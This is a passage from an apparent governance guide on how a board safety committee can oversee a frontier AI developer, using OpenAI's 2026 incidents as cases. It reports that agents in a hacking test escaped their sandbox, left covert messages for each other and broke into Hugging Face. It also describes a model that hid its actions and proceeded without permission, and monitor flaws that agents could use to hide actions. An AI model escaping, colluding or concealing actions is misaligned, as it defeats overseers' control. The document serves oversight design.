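| 4. Share of sessions that monitors cover | 96% | 91% | At least 95% | Yes |
| 5. Unauthorised actions, serious and minor | 0 and 14 | 1 and 22 | No serious ones | Partly |
| 6. Longest time staff took to notice an unauthorised action | 9 hours | 19 days | 24 hours | Yes |
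| 7. Safety repairs past their deadline | 4 | 2 | At most 3 | Yes |
| 8. People who can copy the model's weights | 64 | 58 | At most 60 | Yes |

Three short notes go under the table. One describes any change to a test or definition since the last report, one gives the head of safety's biggest current worry in plain words, and one lists the decisions the committee needs to make.

Three rows have broken their limits, and they probably describe one problem. The serious incident took 19 days to notice because it happened in an unmonitored session. Row 3 improved because the monitors caught more of the staged attempts, but it covers only monitored sessions. If escape attempts are equally common in monitored and unmonitored sessions, the company's overall detection rate would have fallen from about 88% last quarter (92% of 96%) to about 86% this quarter (94% of 91%). Directors can do this calculation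 themselves if both rows are on the same page.

The number of minor unauthorised actions also rose from 14 to 22. Better monitoring doesn't explain the rise, because row 4 went down. Staff may have run more sessions, so the chair should ask for the number per session. Row 1 is within its limit, but another rise of seven points would take it to 43%, so the committee should ask about stronger safeguards before the next training run. The committee's escalation triggers determine what happens once a score passes its limit.

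The measures that carry over use units that mean the same thing everywhere, such as days, people and overdue repairs. The first two rows have no common scale. A score of 36% depends on which hacking tasks the company chose, so directors can compare it with the company's earlier scores on the same tasks but not with a competitor's. Row 2 also has only 40 people in each group, so a gap of three could easily be chance, though the real effect could also be as large as ten in 40. The word "serious" in row 5 has no agreed meaning, so that row carries over only in part.

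Cybersecurity hasn't solved this problem, even though it started much earlier. The SEC considered requiring companies to publish security metrics but decided against it, because no commenter had identified any that seemed suitable. An AI committee will probably have to use its own scales for years, so it should write down why it chose each limit, or nobody will be able to explain two years later why one was set at 40%.

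The head of safety should send the report directly to the committee's members within two weeks of the quarter's end. The chief executive can attach comments but not edit it. Each quarter the committee picks two rows of the report for its own staff to recheck against the raw records. New York's yearly signature requirement would also work well here. Once a year, the head of safety and the chief executive could both sign a statement that the four reports were accurate, or list what was wrong and when they will correct it.

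The committee should be told of a serious incident in writing within 24 hours of any employee noticing it, without waiting for the quarterly report. If the deadline instead ran from when the company decides that an event is material, as the SEC's does, executives could spend the first days debating how serious it was.

### How an accurate report can mislead

A report can mislead directors even when every figure in it is correct, and averages are the most familiar cause. According to data the SEC cited, companies in 2021 took an average of 80 days to disclose a breach after discovering it, but the median was 56 days. A few very slow companies pulled the average up, and neither number shows how long the slowest took.

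Suppose that, in the invented report, staff noticed each of the 22 minor actions after two hours and the serious one after 19 days. The average is just under 22 hours, which is within the 24-hour limit, and the median is two hours. A team could truthfully report either figure without the committee learning of the 19-day delay. For rare, severe events, the worst case is usually the best figure to request, so row 6 uses it.

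Directors like traffic-light colours because they are quick to read, but the colours can hide important changes. If green means "within the limit", the hacking score is green at both 29% and 36%, and the most important trend on the page disappears. An overall colour is worse. With five of the eight rows within their limits, an executive might honestly mark the quarter amber, which most directors would take to mean that things are broadly under control. Deciding where green ends is also a decision about risk, and in many companies the people whose work is being rated make that decision. Colours do little harm if the report shows the limit and the last two figures beside them and the committee sets the boundaries.

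A changed definition is the hardest of these faults to notice because the new figure looks just like the old one. The trade groups that wrote to the SEC in April wanted "incident" to cover only events that cause "actual harm", while the current rule also counts events that put systems in jeopardy. They had a point, since a broad definition can overwhelm directors and investors with trivial events. But a company that applied the narrower definition to row 5 might report one unauthorised action this quarter, or none, instead of 23, even though its models had behaved in exactly the same way. Reporting serious and minor actions separately keeps the trivial events from obscuring the serious ones while still counting them all.

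Tests can change in the same way. If the hacking test has 100 tasks and the team replaces ten that the model can do with ten harder ones that it can't, the score drops from 36% to 26%. The team may have good reasons, such as old tasks having leaked onto the internet. As the case of JPMorgan's risk model suggested, the committee should approve such changes first. The report should then show the old and new figures together for four quarters. If staff can no longer run the old test, the report should show a break in the series and explain why.

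## Finding out what executives have not reported

A safety committee can get an accurate report every quarter and still miss the most important thing that happened, because executives left it out or didn't know about it. OpenAI's directors have faced both problems. In November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been candid with them. In May 2026 an OpenAI team saw AI agents getting onto the internet without permission, and the company took nearly two months to work out what this had led to. A committee can talk to staff privately, set up reporting channels that executives don't control and hire outside assessors, but each of these methods can miss things.

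### Why a tougher board may hear less

Information asymmetry is the gap between what executives know and what directors can find out. Some of it is unavoidable, because executives work at the company every day and directors don't. But executives also choose how much to tell directors. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models that choice mathematically. A board both advises and monitors the chief executive, and good information helps it do both. So a chief executive who shares more gets better advice but also closer scrutiny.

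Suppose a plan is worth 100 to the chief executive, and good advice from directors would add 10. Friendly directors who knew everything would block the plan 5% of the time. The chief executive would lose 5 on average, less than the advice adds, and so gains by informing them. Independent directors who knew everything would block it 20% of the time, for an average loss of 20, so the chief executive does better by telling them as little as possible. The independent board therefore has less information and may stop fewer bad plans than the friendly one.

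Adams and Ferreira concluded that a board friendly to management can be the best choice, but their result concerns shareholders and managers, and a frontier model can also harm other people. A chief executive also has less reason to share information with a safety committee than with an ordinary board, because the committee gives little advice that the chief executive wants. If the advice in the example were worth only 2, the chief executive would withhold information even from friendly directors.

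The example also suggests that independent sources can make executives more open, even if those sources rarely tell the committee anything new. A chief executive benefits from hiding a problem only if the directors are unlikely to learn of it from anyone else. If an engineer or an auditor would probably tell them anyway, a chief executive who hides it gains little and risks being dismissed.

### What OpenAI's directors said in 2023

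On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board announced that it was removing Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples, so the employees and investors who wanted him back had little reason to change their minds.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that OpenAI's board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund, which invested in other AI companies, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

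The journalist Keach Hagey described two more cases in her book *The Optimist* (2025). In late 2022 Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and the independent directors found out because an employee happened to mention it to one of them after a board meeting. A committee can make requests like Toner's routine by asking to see the record behind any claim that a safety review took place.

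After Altman returned, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. The lawyers concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust. They did not think the dismissal arose from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. They also concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

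Altman said he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor, the new chair, and Larry Summers, another new director, also rejected her claims. They argued in *The Economist* that ChatGPT had started as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

Their point about ChatGPT is fair, since few people at OpenAI expected it to matter so much. But its release also shows the risk of letting executives decide which launches are too minor to mention. The lawyers' conclusion does not settle whether the directors received false information. A board can dismiss someone because it has lost trust in him, partly because of what he said about safety. Without the full report, outsiders can't tell how the lawyers judged the individual examples.

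In October 2025, in pretrial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever said he had sent the old board's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing chief executive Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. Most of the evidence was screenshots from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge was. The memo gave the directors information that had not come through Altman, but the evidence was second-hand and they would have struggled to defend it in public.

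Zico Kolter testified at the trial on 12 May 2026 that executives had not resisted the SSC's requests, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain cites. His testimony could cover only matters that had reached the committee. The same day, an OpenAI agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file, which was the first sign of the trouble that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

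### From the first warning to the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the fullest account of who noticed what. The attack it describes began during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but it let them install software through a shared storage service, which they learned to use to leave each other messages.

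| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first note on the storage service | No sign that anyone did |
| About 26 May | Agents got onto the internet without permission | An internal team saw this and some of the messages |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the message board during ExploitGym | On-call staff, who advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test |
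| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashed the service, and staff found that someone had gained administrator control | The security team and the leaders handling the crash |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | The staff who restarted them |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No sign that anyone did |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected | Staff who did not yet suspect OpenAI's own agents |
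| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to stop the tests and link them to the break-in | The security team, and then executives |

OpenAI staff had noticed the agents' behaviour at least three times before the attack. Staff who responded on 27 June had worked out that the agents were using a message board, but the leaders who handled the crash a week later did not know the board existed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet within a day.

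Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Nothing in its account suggests that executives hid the problem from directors, and the executives don't seem to have known about it. Such ignorance is harder for a committee to deal with than concealment. Altman might well have given an honest but wrong answer if Kolter had asked him in June whether any agents had escaped.

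OpenAI also has monitoring systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Few directors would have guessed that these tests were unmonitored, but any of them could have asked which tests ran without monitoring.

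### When the SSC heard about it

The earliest public evidence that the SSC knew about the incident is a 21 July post in which OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on its new controls. OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack only the day before, so either it had given very few briefings or the committee had already been hearing about the earlier problems. OpenAI's technical report doesn't show which. It describes the response teams reporting regularly to executives, and mentions the SSC only as the board-level overseer of the company's safety practices. In September, Not For Private Gain still could not tell whether anyone had informed the committee of the earlier escapes.

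The outside investigation also could not establish what OpenAI's employees had told each other or the board, though it could explain what the agents did. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board. But OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excluded the sighting in May, the decision of 27 June, the crash and the week in which OpenAI failed to notice the attack. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its response to such incidents.

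A court may eventually get more detail. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, alleging that the company had missed or ignored signs of escaping agents while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled. According to the complaint, as reported in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The SSC presumably heard about some of these cases, but there is no public count of how many. No court has ruled on the allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem every major developer had found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

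### The dispute over the preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in a statement added to Constantin's article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

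The two accounts agree that senior staff are responsible for separate subjects, but disagree about whether those staff still form a team. It would be more useful for the SSC to ask who combines their findings. If an agent exploits a flaw to cheat on a test, that could be a security problem, a training problem or a sign of dangerous ability, and the specialist in each subject could reasonably leave it to another. Jain may well combine the findings. The committee can check by asking her for one written assessment of the company's most capable model, with the specialists' disagreements included.

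The change also came when the SSC most needed a reliable source among the staff, and the people it would have asked were changing jobs. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack.

### Hearing from staff without executives in the room

The simplest remedy is for the safety committee to meet privately with the head of safety. The New York Stock Exchange already requires listed companies' audit committees to meet their internal auditors separately from management. These sessions are easier if the head of safety reports directly to the committee, as in the model charter, because the committee then has a say over that person's pay and dismissal.

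But the head of safety also depends on other people's reports. In May 2026 the people who knew about the escaping agents were an internal team, so a private talk with a senior manager might have produced nothing. The committee should therefore meet a few engineers from lower down as well, and choose them itself from a staff list. Open questions work best:

- What did you see this quarter that you thought someone should have stopped?
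- Whom did you tell, and what did they do?
- Which tests or training runs have no monitoring?

The first two might have uncovered the message board in June if the committee happened to pick the right engineers. The third would probably have worked with almost anyone who ran the tests.

Staff may still worry about their careers. If only two people know about a failed test and the chair asks the chief executive about it, the source is easy to guess. The chair can protect the source by asking about several tests at once, or by having the committee's own staff find the same evidence in the records first. The committee can also offer an interview to every safety employee who leaves, since speaking openly is less risky for them.

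Executives can reasonably object that engineers disagree constantly, and that a director who hears one side of a technical argument may mistake it for a scandal. Private sessions can also make managers defensive, so they write less down. Sutskever's memo is an example of what can go wrong when directors rely on a few unhappy insiders. The committee should treat what it hears as a reason to check, and ask executives for their account before drawing any conclusion.

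### Internal audit and whistleblower channels

Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company follows its own rules. Many report their findings to the audit committee, which makes them harder for a chief executive to silence. Safety auditors could have looked at the 27 June alert and asked why the test was still running.

Auditors would have to choose their samples carefully. Suppose staff close 300 alerts in a quarter and make one serious mistake. If the auditors recheck 30 alerts at random, they have only a 10% chance of including that one. It would be better to recheck every case in which staff found a model outside its permitted limits and let it continue, which might be a dozen cases. Auditors also tend to check whether staff followed a procedure, and in June OpenAI had not yet written one for agents that secretly cooperate. It announced one in August, with severity levels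 and named teams, but the published outline does not include a point at which staff must tell the SSC.

Whistleblower channels are for cases in which someone knows that a manager is hiding a problem. Since 2002, American law has required the audit committees of listed companies to accept anonymous complaints about accounting. California's frontier AI law requires a similar anonymous channel for severe AI risks, but it mainly protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing critical safety incidents, so an engineer on an ordinary training team may not qualify. A company can open its channel to everyone, including contractors, and send the complaints to the chair of the risk or safety committee as well as the legal department.

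OpenAI promised an anonymous hotline after the WilmerHale review. It would have been useful to someone who thought Altman had misled the board, but less useful in May 2026, when the team that saw the agents' messages probably thought them odd rather than improper. People don't usually call a hotline to report something odd. A short form with the question "What surprised you?" might lead them to report more.

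Hotlines also depend on how a company treats people who talk. Until 2024, staff leaving OpenAI could lose vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, a policy it dropped after press reports. More recently, according to thezvi, it dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. OpenAI may have had good grounds, which the SSC can judge but outsiders can't. It would be sensible for a safety committee to review any dismissal of this kind before it takes effect.

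### The outside assessors at OpenAI

Outside assessors don't depend on the chief executive for promotion, and they may notice problems that staff have become used to. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

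On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first round of longer assessments. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, Transluce examines how developers evaluate their models, and Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
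| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour | OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run only; a broader check of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
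| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and perhaps another eight in early 2027 | It may not publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Signs of trouble inside models during training | Researchers working at OpenAI | It writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals weaken its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the summer's review of monitoring, in which the assessors could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

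The rule on interviews is stricter. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI makes the final choice, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI could therefore leave out an engineer who had seen something worrying.

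Critics say these terms fall well short of Altman's pledge on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. thezvi points out that the assessors are on short pilots, cannot read Slack, where staff discuss their work, and can talk to only some people. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, wrote that he had watched assessors negotiate for small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's pledge, nobody had a good answer. METR had proposed a much broader survey of misbehaviour than OpenAI agreed to, and had asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack.

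OpenAI's case for limits is partly sound. Assessors who work for several developers could carry secrets between them, and full access to a company's messages would expose much that is unrelated to safety. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and notes that this work has no standard rules yet. Nathan Calvin of Encode thinks METR's assignment is extremely narrow but still considers the four projects a reasonable first step.

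As thezvi notes, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This may be the biggest weakness of the assessments. The assessors will look closely at models and tests, but in last summer's failure, people also did not pass on what they had seen. Messages between employees would be the best evidence of that.

### Whether the SSC sees the assessors' findings

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking the agreements to its promises under the White House Accord. Under the Accord, a board committee is supposed to receive such assessors' reports, but the terms that ITPro and thezvi describe don't mention the SSC. The assessors will write for the public and for OpenAI's researchers. Kolter and the rest of the SSC may also receive the reports, though nothing public guarantees it.

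It matters which version of a report the directors get. After the summer's review of monitoring, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. A committee that read only the summary would know less than the managers whose system had failed. Evidence is usually removed because attackers or competitors might use it, but that reason doesn't apply to directors, who already have a legal duty to keep the company's secrets. A member with a business interest in the subject might still have to step aside.

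A safety committee can ask that every assessor's contract require the assessor to send the committee the full report on the day executives receive it, meet with committee members without executives present, and tell them about any request for access that the company refused. The refusals may be as useful as the findings, because the committee can use them to decide where to send its own staff.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and study their training data. The committee should hire these researchers and decide which dates the investigation covers. An investigation of the Hugging Face attack on those terms would have started with the agents' first messages in May and followed each warning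 until it reached the board or people stopped passing it on.

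## Deciding who can stop training, internal use and release

OpenAI's documents clearly give its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) power over releases, but its power over training and internal use is less certain. In August and September 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, released its first model at the highest level of cyber risk and shelved the next one. OpenAI's public explanations don't show what part the committee played in these decisions. Directors would have been too slow to make some of them. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack, the alarm went off about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. Staff or software therefore have to make urgent stops, but directors can keep the decision to restart.

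### Five grades of power

A decision right is the recognised power to make, block or undo a particular decision. Directors can hold five grades of decision right, and the differences between the grades matter most when directors are slow to answer.

| Grade | What directors can do | If no director responds |
|---|---|---|
| Be informed | Read about the decision | It goes ahead |
| Be consulted | Give an opinion that executives must hear but need not follow | It goes ahead |
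| Approve | Agree or refuse before anything happens | It does not go ahead |
| Veto | Block a decision that executives have made | It goes ahead |
| Reverse | Undo a decision that has taken effect | It stays in effect |

Suppose executives want to give 3,000 employees access to a new model on Friday, when the committee's chair is on a long flight. If the committee has to approve access, the employees must wait until she lands, but if it only has a veto, they get access on time.

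The power to reverse a decision is less useful at later stages. A company that stops a training run keeps its saved copies of the model and can resume later. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although customers may depend on it by then. Once it has published the weights, it cannot take them back.

Internal use needs separate treatment because a model can gain a lot of access at that stage, and a committee that can only stop releases has no say over it. For example, OpenAI's staff can let an internal model reach more of the internet and the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's own account.

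### Who holds each power at OpenAI

This table applies the five grades to OpenAI. It combines the SSC's written powers with what OpenAI published up to November 2026.

| | Start or continue training | Use a model internally | Release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be informed | SSC | SSC | SSC |
| Be consulted | Safety Advisory Group, on some decisions | Safety Advisory Group, on some decisions | Safety Advisory Group |
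| Approve | Senior executives | Senior executives | Senior executives, and possibly the SSC |
| Veto | Several senior executives, each alone (proposed in September) | Unclear | SSC |
| Reverse | SSC, in principle | SSC, in principle | SSC |

The most recent source is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. It describes a safety review before research, internal use and external release. Decisions "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group, the panel of OpenAI leaders that recommends safeguards, so executives could settle a case without the group. The SSC oversees the decisions. Its entries in the bottom row are marked "in principle" because OpenAI's frameworks let it reverse executives' decisions but give it explicit power to order a halt only for releases.

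OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Several senior managers would review the documents, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. It mentions the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, all of whom are executives. The guidelines cover neither internal use nor release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

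The head of safety's veto is also the hardest to use. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety department under Amelia (Mia) Glaese, vice president of research and safety, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that the change would involve safety engineers earlier in design and launch decisions. It may do so, but a head of safety who vetoed a training run might also be stopping work that her own manager was responsible for. A committee can make the veto safer to use by requiring its own consent before anyone dismisses the head of safety or cuts her pay.

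The SSC's role under OpenAI's rules seems weaker than first announced. In 2024 OpenAI said the committee would approve its safety framework. Under the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI only has to present material updates to the SSC "for oversight", and its legal department runs the process. The framework also allows a model to be "approved for continued development and internal use" without naming who approves it. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees severe risks, and the framework has no rule for resolving disagreements between that board and the SSC.

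Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the older of its two safety frameworks, so these arrangements may not last. The SSC could ask for the new text to include a version of the table above with a name in every cell.

### Directors' part at other developers

*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of developers' 2025 policies, reports that Anthropic's safety policy provided for high-risk cases to go to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that elects some of its directors. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer would make the final decision, then share it with the board and the Trust before going ahead. Directors could therefore object, but the policy didn't require their agreement. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and version 3, from February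 2026, may have changed who decides and whether directors are told beforehand.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave managers the power to approve. Under a rule quoted in the same comparison, when a model reaches an "alert threshold", a warning level the company sets for dangerous abilities, internal councils such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. Approving a plan is different from approving the model, since a council could accept a plan to add safeguards while training continued.

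Under Meta's February 2025 framework, the company would stop developing a model whose risk it rated "critical" and would not release one it rated "high". Fixing these outcomes in advance prevents arguments about what to do after the rating but makes the rating itself much more important, so a board would want to know who assigns it and whether directors can challenge it. Neither of Meta's two relevant committees has model release in its charter, so power over release would have to come from the full board or a change to a charter.

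At xAI, the relevant directors probably sit on the board of SpaceX, its owner. Filling in the table for xAI would require both xAI's safety framework and the charters of SpaceX's committees.

Directors had even less of a role in the first safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies and found that all of them set conditions for halting development and release. The policies expressed only an intention to explore oversight by boards or outsiders. American government guidance still leaves directors out. On 16 October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary practices under which a developer should start or resume training only if "senior leadership" is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

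### Five decisions at OpenAI in 2026

| Decision | Stage | Date in 2026 | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release | Training | Announced 18 August | Amelia Glaese and Jakub Pachocki |
| Restart the largest planned run | Training | 28 August | OpenAI, without naming anyone |
| Release GPT-6 Astra | Release | 3 September | OpenAI, without naming anyone |
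| Pause training and testing of the most capable models for 11 days | Training | Late September, until 1 October | OpenAI, without naming anyone |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Reported 28 September | Saachi Jain and Sam Altman |

The August pause followed the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to "we" throughout and doesn't mention the board. Glaese and Pachocki, the chief scientist, spoke to the press. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports Glaese saying that staff could not continue their work until the training runs met the stricter requirements, however long that took. This suggests that executives were willing to accept a costly delay, but it doesn't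 show whether directors had asked for one.

OpenAI's decision to release Astra would have been the best test of the SSC's power. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity, where its framework requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", but it does not name any person or committee that reached this conclusion.

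A committee with a right to approve would have had many questions about Astra. The model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to get past its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. If an attacker could try ten different methods, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other protections behind the refusals. It also limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Whether all this was enough is a judgement about acceptable risk, which the SSC exists to check.

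OpenAI resumed its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra had reached Critical. If the SSC can halt only releases, its members could have examined Astra in great detail without having any formal say over the run that would produce its successor.

On 20 September a model in training got onto the internet through a fault in OpenAI's network settings. In response, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. The Tribune reported that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, but attributed the decision to the company without saying who there made it.

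In a separate case, OpenAI held off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, saying publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor had been about what it had done, and that it was worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside services when that might be unsafe. Altman called the decision "normal course" in a television interview (thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

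The company hopes to train the same base model further and build later versions of GPT-6 from it, so shelving the release didn't end the model's development. It is unclear whether staff may still use GPT-6.1 Astra internally. A committee should make separate decisions about further training and internal use. A model that hides its actions from customers could also hide them from the company's own engineers.

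The SSC may have taken part in all five decisions, but its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI could add one line to each announcement saying whether the committee approved the decision or was only notified of it, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### Thirty minutes and thirty hours

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity of the agents that attacked Hugging Face to see whether its newer monitoring would have caught them. Business Today and The Tribune reported the result, which can be roughly compared with how fast a committee can act.

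| Time after the escape | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Agents leave their test environment |
| About 30 minutes | The new monitoring alerts the security team |
| About 1 hour | Staff have either shown that the alert is false or paused the agents, under the rule OpenAI announced in August |
| More than 30 hours | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| About 48 hours | Latest time for a committee meeting under the model charter, which allows two days |

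A committee that used its full two days would meet up to 18 hours after the break-in. Suppose it tried to go faster, and staff needed six hours to work out what happened, the company secretary needed 12 to find a time when enough directors could talk, and the call took two. The committee would decide 20 hours after the alert, just in time to protect Hugging Face. But the agents would have been loose for most of a day and could have reached another target sooner.

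The 30-minute figure may be optimistic, since OpenAI ran the replay itself and its engineers already knew what had happened. The September incident is better evidence because it was live. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. This was on a Sunday, and the Hugging Face break-in had begun on a Saturday. Directors are harder to gather at weekends, but a large AI developer has staff on call.

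Restarting is a much slower decision. After the September incident, OpenAI took 11 days to resume training. A committee that met two days after the alert would have had nine days to question engineers, ask for more tests and vote. If the committee met after the repairs were ready, the company might lose a little time, but the delay would not put anyone outside the company in more danger.

The board can authorize staff in advance to stop a training run and leave restarts to the committee. Many people should be able to stop a run, including fairly junior engineers, because a mistaken stop is easy to undo. After a serious incident, only the committee should be able to allow a restart, because a mistaken restart could let the same thing happen again.

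### Escalation triggers

The list below applies that division of power to the escalation triggers the model charter calls for. The numbers in the list are judgement calls, except for the 30-minute limit, which is OpenAI's own.

| Trigger | Immediate action | What waits for the committee |
|---|---|---|
| A model acts outside its test environment | Software or the on-call engineer stops the run | Whether to restart |
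| Staff can't clear a top-priority alert in 30 minutes | The run pauses automatically | Nothing, if the alert proves false |
| Monitoring fails, or someone tampers with it | The run pauses until monitoring works | Any request to run without monitoring |
| A test score passes a danger threshold | Staff freeze the model's access to tools and people | Whether to continue training, internal use or release |
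| A released model contributes to serious harm | The head of safety or the chief executive, acting alone, restricts or withdraws it | Whether to restore it |
| Executives overrule the head of safety | The decision doesn't take effect | Whether it should |
| Staff record a third similar minor incident in a quarter | The head of safety tells the chair within a day | Whether to investigate |

The third and last triggers are based on the summer's events. OpenAI ran its hacking test without the monitoring that might have caught the agents, and staff noticed odd behaviour three times before the attack, but nobody connected the cases. The federal agencies' guidance also calls for shutdown policies that cover monitoring outages and tampering.

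Under OpenAI's August rule, staff who cannot clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes "are expected to pause the activity". An engineer then has to halt a colleague's expensive run without being sure that anything is wrong, perhaps in the middle of the night. On-call staff faced a similar choice on 27 June and advised letting the test continue. The September guidelines are better on this point because the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged the alert in time.

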